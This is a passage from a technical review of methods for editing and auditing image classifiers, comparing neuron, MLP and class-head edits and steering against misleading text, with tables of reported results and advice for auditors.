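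Randomly chosen weights in the same layers worked about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps most weights unchanged. They did clearly worse than the learned choice only when the edit covered less than 1.65% of the model's parameters. The best layers to edit may differ from one error to the next. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between layers when editing a convolutional network, and argues that no layer fixed in advance is sure to be the best.

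Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, compare an edit of MLP weights with one that leaves the weights alone. Their example is a classifier that recognises objects poorly in snow. They use snowy and ordinary pictures of an object to estimate how snow shifts CLIP's final representation, corrected for the shift in an untrained encoder. They then either subtract this shift from the representation directly, or train the last MLP layer and its layer normalisation to produce the same change. The table gives the accuracy on snowy pictures of seven classes:

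| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Retraining on the correct labels | 55.8% | 55.8% | 75.3% |
| Random shift of the same size | 26.2% | 16.2% | 49.7% |
| Matching each picture to its class (DirMatch) | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Subtracting the snow shift | 69.7% | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Training the last MLP layer | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |

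Subtraction alone produces most of the improvement. Training the MLP layer adds between 3 and 7 points, but the test used only about 100 pictures, so sampling error is around 4 points. The method trains the whole layer and doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. The scores cover only snowy pictures, so they don't measure how the edit affects ordinary ones.

### Editing the class head instead

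None of these comparisons includes an edit of the class head, which is the obvious alternative when a model confuses two classes. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) let language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, edit any weight of a classifier without using gradients. The classifiers were ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks. Astra changed the final layer's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. They edited earlier layers only 18 times, and all but one of those edits changed a normalisation layer in a convolutional network.

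A typical edit moves images from the wrong class $y$ to the right class $t$. The editor finds a direction $d$ that separates the misclassified images from others in the final representation $z$, then adds $\beta d$ to the row of the class head for $t$ and subtracts it from the row for $y$. The logits change by

$$\Delta z_t = \beta\, d\cdot z, \qquad \Delta z_y = -\beta\, d\cdot z$$

and images with no component along $d$ keep their scores.

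Ropinski and Kranz score each correction by the share of targeted errors it fixes minus the share of other, previously correct images it breaks. For an ordinary ViT-B/16, Astra scored 0.67 and Opus 0.61 on confusions between groups of CIFAR-100 classes. On misclassified sketches, they scored 0.82 and 0.81. Training a network to be easy to edit raised the scores for confusions to 0.75 for Astra and 0.74 for Opus but made no real difference for sketches. Whatever the training method, the edits lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 points.

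The editors' preference for the class head doesn't prove that it is the best place to edit, because finding and editing the right MLP neurons would have been very difficult under their limits. They could read weights only 30 times, and each reading returned at most 512 numbers, fewer than the 768 in a single value vector of ViT-B/16. Their scores are still a standard for neuron-based corrections, since a few changes to two rows of the class head can fix many errors of the same kind.

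Class-head edits can also reduce a model's reliance on misleading backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so a model may learn to classify birds by their backgrounds. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edited the last layer of a ViT-B/16 and raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 89.30% to 93.55%, cutting that group's errors by about 40%. Average accuracy fell from 96.75% to 96.16%.

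Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem by mean-ablating transcoder features that occurred in the circuit for only one of the two backgrounds, then classifying the birds with a linear probe on CLIP. Accuracy for water birds on land rose by 23%, compared with 5% with a sparse autoencoder. As a control, they also ablated random highly active features. The gain is much larger than that of the class-head edit, but the two models started from different accuracies, and the class-head edit's model, which started at 89.30%, could gain at most 10.7 points. Testing both corrections on the same model would show which works better.

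In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, removing a single learned feature found in one image's circuit made the classifier less dependent on cues such as graffiti on freight cars, with little loss of accuracy. The result was close to that of SpuFix, an existing method for the same problem, but apparently not better.

### Steering against misleading text

Żukowska and colleagues used circuits made of connections to reduce how often text written on an image misleads OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They used pairs of images with and without the text to search for the circuit that carries its influence. For each component $j$ in the circuit, they scaled the activations to length 1 and averaged the difference between the two versions, which gives a direction $v_j$ that represents the text's influence at each position.

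When the model processes a new image, the method removes part of this direction from the component's output $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}\right) v_j$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The maximum ensures that the method only removes the direction when it is present and never adds it. The table gives results averaged over 13 words, before and after steering:

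| Type of text | Images labelled with the written word | Accuracy on images with text | Accuracy on images without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small, repeated | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

$\alpha$ was chosen so that the text misled the model about 90% less often, so the large drop in the first column partly follows from that choice. The other columns are more informative. For large and small text, steering restores most of the lost accuracy and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by only a little over one point. For text along the border, accuracy on ordinary images falls by about seven points, which may be too much for a model that rarely processes images with such text. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit didn't have the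 same effect, so the choice of connections matters.

This is good evidence for the circuits but not for neurons, since the components are attention heads and whole MLP layers. The method doesn't use information about which of a layer's 3,072 neurons respond to letters. Such a correction also doesn't require a circuit. In a smaller test with six classes, Kim and Do subtracted the influence of text from CLIP's final representation and raised accuracy on misleading images from 76.7% to 98.9% in ViT-B/32. The test images differed, so the two results don't show which method is better, but Kim and Do's simpler method is an important baseline.

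### What an auditor can conclude from a list of top neurons

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a classifier labels buses in snow as snowplows, a mistake Kim and Do mention. An interpretability tool returns the top ten neurons for "snowplow", and the images that most activate one of them are full of snow.

The auditor should first find out how the tool ranked the neurons. If it used activation size, the list may consist largely of neurons that fire for most classes. If it used an attribution score for the "snowplow" logit, the neuron probably raised that score on the images tested. Such a neuron is a good starting point, particularly in a late block of a strongly pretrained model, where *ReMem* found critical neurons that were highly predictive of a class. Most of the conclusions an auditor would like to draw need further tests:

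| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The neuron raised the "snowplow" score on these images | Mean ablation of the neuron on the same images |
| Snow causes the mistake | Pictures of the same buses with and without snow |
| The model depends on this neuron to recognise snowplows | Ablation of the neuron alone and together with similar ones, compared with equally active neurons |
| Changing the neuron would correct the mistake | Tests on new pictures of buses in snow, real snowplows and other classes, compared with an edit of the class head |
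| The model doesn't use company logos, because no listed neuron responds to them | Pictures with and without logos |

The last conclusion is the most dangerous, because an auditor may take a list of ten top neurons that shows no sign of a bias as proof that the model doesn't have it. A decision depends on far more than ten neurons. A logo, for example, could affect the prediction through many weak neurons, through attention, or through a neuron whose top images show something else. No list of top neurons can rule this out, but comparing the model's predictions on pictures that differ only in the logo tests for it directly.

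A neuron's label can be misleading even when the ranking is sound. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026), researchers tried to edit one fact in a language model with image input, that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The neuron with the highest score responded mainly to words that begin with "War", such as "Ward". Editing it changed how the model handled those letters but didn't reliably change the fact. In an image classifier, a neuron labeled "snow" might likewise respond to any bright, even surface. Testing it on pictures of white sand or an overexposed road would help show whether it does.

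Some failures arise when a model is moved to a new system, rather than from what its neurons have learned. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, including cases where the colour channels arrived in the wrong order. A language-model agent inspected activations and weights and repaired 123 of 162 faulty models. In ViT-B/16, however, it overlooked faults that lowered accuracy by only one to three points until the researchers gave it activation statistics from the intact model. They recommend comparing directly with the original model when it is available. An auditor should therefore keep the original model, or at least a record of its normal activations, and repeat the neuron analysis after any fine-tuning.
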